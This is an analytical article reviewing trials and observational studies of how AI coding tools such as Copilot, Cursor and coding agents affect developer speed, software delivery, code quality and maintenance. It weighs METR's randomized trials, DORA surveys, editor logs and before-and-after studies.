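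Many of the developers who could use Copilot didn't, which complicates estimating its effect on those who did. Suppose that developers without access complete an average of 10 pull requests a month and those with access complete 11, but only 40% of those with access use the tool. The users must have produced all of the difference, so they completed an average of 2.5 more (1 divided by 0.4), a gain of 25%. Dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the error by 2.5. Cui and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, which gives more weight to weeks when use differed most between the groups.

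| Company | Change in weekly pull requests among users | 95% interval | Weight in the combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2022–23 | +27% | +2% to +53% | 64% |
| Accenture, 2023 | +18% | −19% to +55% | 30% |
| Electronics manufacturer, 2023 | +54% | −30% to +138% | 6% |
| Combined | +26% | +6% to +46% | |

The intervals and weights follow from the published standard errors. Most of the evidence comes from Microsoft, where the difference in use between the two groups was large for only a short time. Only 8.5% of the developers with access signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised that to 42.5%. Microsoft ended the trial early, in April, because developers in the control group had heard about AI tools and wanted Copilot too. Accenture abandoned an earlier trial after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that trial's very uncertain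 results lowers the combined gain to 21%.

Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without random assignment, by comparing how output changed as developers adopted Copilot. This method gave a gain of 8% at Microsoft, where the randomized estimate was 27%, and 53% at Accenture, where the randomized estimate was 18%. The randomized estimates are too imprecise to establish exactly how wrong the others were, but such large differences in opposite directions are a good reason not to trust before-and-after figures from a single company.

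Pull requests are an imperfect measure of output, because a developer using AI might split the same work into more of them. Cui and colleagues argue that company norms keep the typical size of a pull request fairly stable. They also found signs that newer and more junior staff gained the most, which left open how much AI helps experts working on code they already know well.

### METR's 2025 trial

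METR designed its trial for such experts, and avoided counting output by fixing the tasks in advance. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers of large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The projects averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code. The developers had worked on them for five years on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour. The trial worked as follows:

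1. Each developer listed real tasks that their project needed, such as bugs to fix, and broke up any that would take more than about two hours.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for that task.
4. They did the work, usually while recording their screens, and sent it for the project's normal review. They then reported their total time, including any changes that the reviewers asked for.

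When the coin toss allowed AI, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average, but by chance they were also somewhat harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

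log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and β compares tasks that the developers had expected to take equally long. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. In the published result, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, which implies that β was about 0.174. The interval ran from 2% to 39% longer.

Becker and colleagues' checks supported the result. On tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on recording length and 24% based on the times developers reported. Developers broke the ban on AI in only 3 of 54 recordings. Among developers who finished all their assigned tasks, the slowdown was 21%.

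The recordings and interviews suggest several causes. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. With AI allowed, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They also seemed to lose more time on the kinds of tasks they knew best. By contrast, one developer using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time thought AI had saved him three hours. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as tentative because the trial was too small to compare groups of tasks reliably.

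Inexperience with the tools might explain the result, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. Their results did not improve over their first 50 hours with it, though that may be too short a period. Only one developer reported more experience than that, and that developer appeared to be faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that he had understated his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been slower with AI, and counting him reduces the apparent gain among experienced users from about 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether experience makes a difference.

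### Believed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. For a task that would take an hour without AI, they expected to need 46 minutes with it, took 71, and believed they had taken 48. Outside experts' predictions were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists 38%.

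The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without). They could generally tell which tasks would take longer, but they were wrong about whether AI would shorten them.

Developers can also underestimate their gains. In the Copilot trial of 2022, participants estimated a 35% increase in productivity, far below the gain that Peng and colleagues measured. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the two trials and concludes that AI can exceed expectations on constrained, well-defined tasks. The errors in the two trials went in opposite directions, so a self-reported gain could be far too high or far too low. It would therefore be a mistake to correct every self-reported gain by subtracting the 40 or so percentage points by which METR's developers were wrong.

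### Why 16 developers can be enough

For the question that Becker and colleagues asked, the number of tasks in the METR trial matters more than the number of participants (16), which critics often object to. The trial randomly assigned 246 tasks to be done with or without AI. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel out. The interval of 2% to 39% is so wide because it already accounts for the modest number of tasks.

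The number of developers matters much more for conclusions about the whole profession. The interval describes how the result might have varied if the random assignment had come out differently for these people and tasks. Applying it to other developers would require treating the 16 as a random sample of a larger group, but METR found them through its own contacts and by approaching active contributors to popular projects.

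As an invented example, suppose that AI makes tasks take 19% longer for experts on large, old projects and 30% less time for everyone else, and that a tenth of developers are such experts. Across the profession, tasks would then take about 25% less time on average. A trial with 16,000 of the experts would estimate the 19% slowdown very precisely, but that figure would be wrong for the profession as a whole. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising in this way, and say that their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code.

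### The follow-up

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and included smaller and newer projects. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, a post by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), reports the early results.

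| Developers | Change in time with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out the possibility that AI made no difference. Still, a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that a swing as large as the one from +19% in the first trial to −18% in the follow-up would occur by luck alone only about one time in forty. However, the calculation compares ten returning developers with all 16 from the first trial, and the two trials may have included different kinds of task.

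Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, points out that some online posts presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. But METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, though METR thinks only a minority of tasks were affected.

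Even a few missing tasks can greatly change a trial's result. One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. If a developer had two tasks like that and eight others that take 2 hours either way, all ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If she held back the two long ones, the trial would show no saving.

Other problems probably pushed the estimate in the same direction. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the long ones, work without AI would look quicker than it was. Developers who did something else while an agent worked also found it hard to say how much of their own time the agent's task had taken, and some may have counted the waiting time.

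METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the estimate. This seems right, but it assumes that developers can tell which tasks AI helps with most. The first trial gives some reason to doubt that, since its participants were wrong about whether AI helped them at all. Developers would probably find it easier to recognise a tenfold difference than a 20% one, though.

The missing tasks also make it less clear what a trial should measure. If the developer in the example would never have spent 20 hours on either of the long tasks, AI let her do two extra jobs rather than saving her 36 hours, and those jobs may not be worth much.

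The academic who built a website, discussed earlier, raised the same problem. Her speed gain was 1x on the work she would have done anyway and 3.9x on the tasks she actually did. In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) shows that the gain in value should lie between those two measures if people divide their time sensibly.

METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and returning to set tasks. It could also have each developer work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Developers would then have less reason to hold back individual tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR could also use questionnaires, like its later one that asked about speed and value separately, but these record what developers believe about their speed, which may be wrong.

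### What refusing to work without AI shows

These refusals spoiled METR's measurement, but they are useful evidence about product-market fit. The trial paid people to work on their own open-source projects, on tasks they chose and might have done anyway. Suppose a developer had 20 hours of such work planned. Joining would earn her $1,000 but require her to do about half of the work without AI. If she refuses because of that restriction, she values having AI for those ten hours at more than $1,000, or $100 an hour. The real figure would be lower if she also disliked logging her tasks and times.

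Giving up money is stronger evidence of demand than telling a survey that one would be "very disappointed" to lose a tool. Because the trial banned every generative AI tool, a refusal shows demand for the whole category rather than for one product. However, METR does not report how many people refused, and the lower pay made refusing cheaper. At $150 an hour, the same developer would have given up $3,000. The first trial suggests that pay was not the only reason for refusing. One participant, who had earned the higher rate, said afterwards that he was unlikely to take part again because he didn't want to do half of his work without AI.

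People might refuse to work without AI because it makes them faster, and the participant who avoided 20-hour tasks clearly thought it did. They might also find working with AI more comfortable, and prefer it even when the work is tedious and takes a little longer. After the first trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed the group down on average. Some may have wrongly believed that it saved time, but one said that working with AI "felt like less effort".

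Habit is a third possibility. One developer in the follow-up compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Developers who rely on AI may also become worse at working without it, in which case a trial would find a gain partly because the comparison group had become slower. There is still little evidence for this. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 52 developers in which those with AI help scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations. But the trial tested how developers learn new skills, so it doesn't show that experienced developers lose the ones they already have.

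Any of these reasons is enough for product-market fit among users. An employer might also pay for a tool that makes work more comfortable if that helps it keep good staff, but it would probably pay less than for a tool that doubled their output.

Trials can also measure demand directly. In 2022, Peng and colleagues asked their participants for the highest monthly price at which they would still want to hear about Copilot's release. The average was $27 among those who had just used it and $17 among those who had only watched a demonstration. Because participants were randomly assigned to these groups, the $10 difference is probably due to using Copilot, although naming a price is much easier than paying it. In the trial with social scientists, 31% of those given Claude Code paid for it after their free months ended.

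Demand used to be weaker. From 2022 to 2024, before coding agents, 30% to 40% of developers at the three companies that Cui and colleagues studied never tried Copilot, even though it was free to them and worked inside their usual editor. It is hard to imagine a similar result at a large software company now.

### Trials with newer tools

Good experimental evidence on agents is scarce. The largest trial of them with professional developers appears to be METR's follow-up, which is unreliable. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) isn't quite right in stating that every earlier study of AI and productivity examined code completion or chat. METR's first participants used Cursor's agent mode in 55% of the tasks where AI was allowed, and many in the follow-up used newer agents.

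*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a much smaller comparison in industrial robotics, in which developers worked through six tasks, some with a coding agent and some without. On the first of two days, those with the agent took at least as long on every task, and an automatic check found 25 violations in their solutions, against 11 in the others. This is a reason not to assume that agents help everywhere, but the study involved few people and specialised work, and a single day shows little about what people can do with practice.

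Most of the recent evidence has no randomized control group, and some of it points to much larger gains. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers that coding agents alone more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Epoch AI treats its estimate of the time Codex saves engineers as an upper limit, because without AI they would have built less or built it differently. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, also found that agents raise coding productivity, but that slower code review kept some of that gain from increasing firms' output.

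The early trials are out of date as estimates of what AI does today. The Copilot that Peng and Cui tested could only suggest the next piece of code, while current agents can complete some software projects that would take a person days or weeks, according to METR. The 56% and 26% gains therefore describe older tools. So does the 19% slowdown, which was measured with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and older models and is not evidence that current AI makes developers slower. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, and models have improved a great deal since then.

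Some causes of that slowdown have probably weakened more than others. Better models produce fewer suggestions that developers have to discard, but they may still lack an expert's unwritten knowledge of a ten-year-old project, such as why an odd line has to stay to support older data. Gains could therefore remain smaller for experts working on old code than for people starting something new, even if both are now positive.

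The gap between belief and measurement is probably less out of date, because it arose from developers' difficulty in estimating how long a task would have taken without AI. Agents may make that harder, since developers who rarely work without AI have fewer recent examples for comparison. A company that wanted its own figure could decide at random whether to allow AI on each task, as METR did, if its developers were willing to do half of them without it.

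## Software delivery, code quality and maintenance after adoption

A developer who writes code twice as fast may not deliver twice as much software, because somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it, release it and keep it working for years. The randomised trials timed single tasks or counted pull requests, so they measured little of this other work.

### How much of the week coding takes

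Suppose a developer spends 16% of a 40-hour week writing code, or 6.4 hours. If AI halves that time, it frees 3.2 hours, or 8% of the week. If she then spends two extra hours a week checking and repairing AI-written code, she keeps only 1.2 hours, or 3%. In general:

share of the week freed = c × (1 − 1/s) − r

Here c is the share of the week spent coding, s is how many times faster coding becomes, and r is the share of the week spent on extra checking and repair. Even if AI wrote all her code instantly and without mistakes, that would free only 16% of her week.

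The 16% is an assumption, and the true share varies with the job and with what counts as coding. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study in which developers used their code editor for only 25% of their time. Halving that time would free 12.5% of the week, minus any extra time spent on review.

The example assumes that AI speeds up only the writing of code, which is still its main use according to *'Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner'* (Hale, 2026). Agents can also help with other work. The Stripe engineer, for example, uses Claude Code to investigate errors. An agent that saved a quarter of the time on 60% of the week would free 15% of the week, nearly twice as much as halving the coding time.

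### DORA's findings on releases

DORA's survey also asked how respondents' teams release software. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) combines the answers into two measures:

- Throughput is how quickly changes reach the live system. It combines the time from saving a change to releasing it, how often the team releases, and how long it takes to recover from a failed release.
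- Instability is how often releases go wrong. It combines the share of releases that need immediate repair with the share that are unplanned and happen because of an incident.

In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025, higher adoption was associated with higher throughput and, again, higher instability.

These results come from survey answers, not release records. DORA gave each respondent an adoption score based on how much they reported relying on AI, how much they trusted its output, and how often they turned to it to solve a problem or complete a task. It then used a statistical model to compare people with different scores but similar personal traits, surroundings and working processes.

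The differences are modest. DORA's chart shows how many standard deviations each outcome changes when the adoption score rises by one standard deviation, and its scale goes up to 0.2. An increase of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average team to about the 58th percentile.

DORA now calls these results comparisons and warns against reading them as effects of AI adoption. Well-run teams may release more often and also adopt AI earlier. Including trust in the adoption score makes this problem worse, because a developer whose AI-written code keeps failing will trust AI less and get a lower score. Adoption would then correlate with good results even if AI had not caused them.

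Both of these biases make AI look better, so they can't easily explain the higher instability. Pressure to release quickly might explain it, since a team with a tight deadline could rely more on AI and also test less. Most respondents (59%) said AI had improved the quality of their code, and only 10% said it had made it worse.

The change in throughput between the two years is also hard to interpret. DORA suggests that people, organisations and tools had adapted, but it redesigned its measure of AI adoption in 2025, and models improved between the surveys.

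DORA found no evidence that AI adoption weakened the link between instability and burnout or poor product performance. It was testing the argument that instability matters less if AI lets a team fix problems quickly. More frequent releases also increase the number of failures. If a team goes from 100 releases a month with 5% failing to 120 with 6% failing, monthly failures rise by 44%, from 5 to 7.2.

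### What editor logs show

Sergeyuk and colleagues, most of whom work for JetBrains, analysed nearly 152 million events logged between October 2022 and October 2024 from 800 users of the company's code editors. Half had used JetBrains' AI assistant at least once a month from April to October 2024, and the other half had never used it. The researchers also surveyed 62 professionals who used AI for coding.

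| What the logs counted | Average monthly change, AI users | Average monthly change, non-users | What surveyed AI users said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | +587 | +75 | 82% were more productive, 57% spent less time coding |
| Deletions | +102 | +7.6 | 44% edited their code more often, 50% saw no change |
| Debugging sessions started | No clear trend | −0.46 | 48% wrote better code, 10% worse |
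| Text pasted from outside the editor | +1 | +0.4 | 37% used more outside code, 19% less |
| Returns to the editor from another window | +6.4 | −7.6 | 26% switched context more, 21% less |

In the last month of the analysis, the average AI user typed about 13,500 more characters than in the first month. AI users made 17 extra deletions for every 100 extra characters, while non-users made 10. AI users may have discarded or reworked more of the assistant's suggestions. Sergeyuk and colleagues cite a study of another tool in which people later deleted 18% of the AI-written code they had accepted.

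The largest difference between the logs and the survey concerns effort. Most surveyed developers said they spent less time coding, but the AI users in the logs typed and deleted more. Half of those surveyed noticed no change in how often they edited their code, although deletions rose steadily in the logs. The survey participants were a separate group, so the comparison can't show that any individual misjudged their own behaviour. Only 67 of the 1,231 people invited completed the survey.

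The study's selection criteria could also have produced some of the difference in the logs. AI users had to be active in each of the last seven months, while non-users only needed some activity in the first month and the last. Months without activity counted as zero. A non-user who spent the summer of 2024 on other work would therefore lower the non-users' trend, but an AI user who did the same would have been excluded.

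Sergeyuk and colleagues acknowledge that the AI users were generally more active anyway, and that some "non-users" may have used ChatGPT or Copilot. They do not claim that the assistant caused the differences. The logs end before coding agents became products, and a count of typed characters would be a poor measure of a developer's work now that an agent may do most of the typing.

### Open-source projects before and after Cursor

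*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 open-source GitHub projects that began using Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers identified these projects by the settings files that Cursor users can save alongside their code, and dated adoption from the first such file. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects in the same programming languages that had similar activity over the preceding months but had not adopted Cursor.

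The method, called difference-in-differences, removes the change that would probably have happened anyway. Suppose a project adds 1,000 lines of code a month before adopting Cursor and 1,500 afterwards, while similar projects without Cursor go from 1,000 to 1,200. The adopter's monthly additions grew by a factor of 1.5 and the others' by 1.2, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or 25% more lines added.

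He and colleagues made this comparison with a model fitted only to months in which a project had not adopted Cursor:

predicted log(outcome) = the project's usual level + the general level that month + adjustments for its age, size and activity

They then compared the prediction for each month after adoption with what actually happened. The intervals below follow from the published standard errors.

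| Outcome | Average change after adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lines added | +29% | +4% to +58% |
| Commits | +3% | −6% to +12% |
| Warnings from an automatic code checker | +30% | +18% to +44% |
| Code complexity | +42% | +27% to +57% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% | −2% to +17% |

Projects added three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, but this gain, which the average obscures, disappeared after two months. The increases in warnings and complexity lasted throughout the six months that He and colleagues tracked.

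Complexity here is a score for how hard code is to follow, based on features such as nested conditions. Much of the increase in warnings and complexity came from having more code. In a second analysis that followed how code size, speed and quality affected each other over time, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity shrank to 9%.

He and colleagues also used this second analysis to test whether complex code slows later work. They report that doubling a project's complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by 64.5%. This appears to be a mistake, because their coefficient of −0.718 implies a cut of 39% (1 − 2^−0.718). Lines added would increase by 64.5% if complexity halved. With the corrected figure, a 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%, far too little to cancel a three- to fivefold gain.

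He and colleagues also doubt that complexity fully explains why the gain disappeared. They think many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and gave it up. Projects kept adding more code in months when someone was still changing Cursor's settings. But people probably change those settings more often when they are busy with a project, so this is only weak support for their explanation.

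The timing of adoption could also explain part of the jump. A developer might set up Cursor just as she begins a major rewrite, and the project would then add a lot of code that month even without AI. Choosing comparison projects by their past activity can't correct for plans that hadn't yet affected the code.

Longer code also raises the count of lines added, and AI can use fifty lines where a person would have used ten. The number of commits, which depends less on code length, barely changed on average. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools, so the results show the effect of adding Cursor to existing practice, not the effect of using AI compared with none.

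The results held for projects that adopted Cursor both before and after it introduced its agent, so improvements in models are a smaller concern for this study. But the latest adopters started in March 2025, so the study provides little evidence about current agents. Most of the projects were also very small, and half had three contributors or fewer. A company with compulsory code review might catch more of the problems, and its developers would find it harder to give up a tool their employer had chosen.

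Other before-and-after studies have found much smaller gains than the trial in which Copilot cut the time for a set task by 56%. He and colleagues summarise three of them, none of which covers modern agents:

- A comparison of software packages in two programming languages, Python and R, found 17.8% more new releases of Python packages after Copilot became available. It could not identify which packages used Copilot, and the boom in AI, much of it programmed in Python, could have contributed.
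- An analysis of Copilot's internal usage data found 6.5% more accepted pull requests per project.
- Daniotti and colleagues used their classifier to estimate that a developer who moves to having AI write 30% of their code makes 2.4% more commits per quarter.

### Review queues

If developers write code faster and nothing else changes, unfinished work can pile up waiting for review. Suppose a team produces 45 changes a week and can review 50. If AI raises its output to 70 changes, the team can release only 50, a gain of 11%, and the queue grows by 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 changes are waiting, which would take four weeks to review.

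Chen and Stratton found this kind of bottleneck in the firms they studied. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a JetBrains survey about software delivery, teams using AI also said the volume of generated changes slowed reviews and made reliability hard to assess. It doesn't give the share of teams that said this.

Companies that sell tools for managing software delivery have much more data, but they benefit if customers believe that delivery is the problem. CircleCI, which runs automatic builds and tests for other companies, analysed more than 28 million of these runs. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, report that average throughput, by CircleCI's own measure, rose 59%, but that almost all of the increase came from the top teams. An average can rise that much even if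 most teams don't change. If nine teams each stay at 10 runs a day and a tenth team goes from 10 to 69, the average rises 59%, from 10 to 15.9.

The top teams may have gained because they used AI better, or because they already had good tests and quick reviews. They may also have been growing for other reasons, such as hiring. CircleCI's records have no comparison group to separate these explanations.

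Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that AI coding assistants led to 98% more merged pull requests and 21% more completed tasks, while organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. These figures come from records that Faros collects for its customers, not from DORA. They imply 64% more pull requests per task (1.98/1.21 = 1.64). Developers may have split the same work into smaller pieces or needed more follow-up changes to finish it. In either case, the increase in pull requests greatly overstates the increase in completed work.

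Handling more code changes can also require spending elsewhere. Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled as its developers used AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). The company responded by changing its testing, its monitoring of live systems and its capacity to undo faulty releases. Any calculation of what AI saved should include the cost of this work. Because the figure is a simple before-and-after comparison, hiring or automated maintenance could also have contributed to the increase.

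### Defects and the cost of maintenance

He et al. cite a study in which projects accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests that Claude Code had generated. This is a good sign that the code was usable, but reviewers can miss defects that cause failures later, and the developers had presumably chosen which of the agent's work to submit.

CircleCI's data provide an early sign of defects because they record when a change to the main version of a program makes the automatic build or tests fail. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), a post from CircleCI's newsletter, reports that the success rate for main versions fell to a five-year low and had recovered by August 2026. A failed build is usually easy to repair, since customers never see it. DORA's instability measure covers failures after release, which are harder to repair, but it relies on respondents' reports.

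A small rise in yearly maintenance can cancel a large saving in coding time. Suppose a feature takes 100 hours to write and 20 hours a year to maintain, or 200 hours over five years. If AI halves the writing time but increases maintenance by half, the five-year total is 50 + 5 × 30, which is also 200 hours. The company has then saved no time, and each further year takes ten more hours than it would have without AI. If the company discards the code after a few months, as it might with a prototype, it keeps most of the saving.

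The 42% rise in code complexity that He and colleagues found is a reason to expect more maintenance work. But they measured the code, not the hours people spent on it, so maintenance work may not have risen by the same amount. They also point out that the complexity score was designed for code written by humans. Code that scores badly may be less of a problem if an agent can read and change it easily.

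### Whether the costs will fall

Supporters of AI coding tools can reply that these problems come from learning to use a new technology. Much of the evidence on code quality comes from 2024 and early 2025, when models made more mistakes and few teams had adapted to them. Better models should produce fewer defects, and they can review code, write tests and repair old programs. If AI reduced maintenance in the example above from 30 hours a year to 15, the five-year total would fall to 125 hours.

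Some of the newer evidence supports this reply. At CircleCI's customers, builds became more reliable within nine months, and developers repaired broken main branches sooner. DORA's result for throughput changed from negative to positive in a year. TechTarget quotes DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey, as saying it is "no surprise" that throughput improves before instability falls, because teams are always under pressure to move faster.

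DORA's later report on the returns from AI describes a dip in productivity for one to three months before output climbs, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), the notes to a podcast episode. In the Cursor projects, output instead jumped and then fell back. Volunteers on a small project can try a tool at once and drop it when it disappoints them, while a company has to train its staff and change its procedures before it gets much benefit.

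Working practices seem to affect how much teams gain from AI tools. In a foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Gene Kim describes a trial at Adidas in which teams that could test and release their software independently gained 20% to 30%, measured by commits, pull requests and the speed of delivering features. Teams whose work depended closely on the company's central business systems gained little or nothing. Adidas did not assign teams to these conditions at random, and its measures partly reflect the volume of work. Still, if the difference is roughly right, a company could get more from its AI tools by improving how it tests and releases software.

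AI could also take over more of the work after coding. Pogorelec reports that 48.8% of organisations in JetBrains' survey used AI for at least one task connected with building, testing or releasing software, but only 8% ran it as a step within a build or test.

But other problems have not eased. DORA found higher instability in both years. Confident Commit reports that the number of runs on unfinished work on a typical day rose 40% between the first quarter of 2026 and August, yet most teams were not delivering faster. Better models could make this worse, because they let each developer start more work without giving people more time to review it. The backlog of changes awaiting review would shrink only if companies trusted AI to approve more of them without a person reading them, or if developers started less work.

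If AI makes maintenance cheaper, that would also affect how to interpret retention. If a company's code becomes so large and complex that only an agent can maintain it at a reasonable cost, the company will keep paying for agents whether or not they have made it more productive. Its payments would then show that it needs the tools, but it would need them partly because of code they had written.
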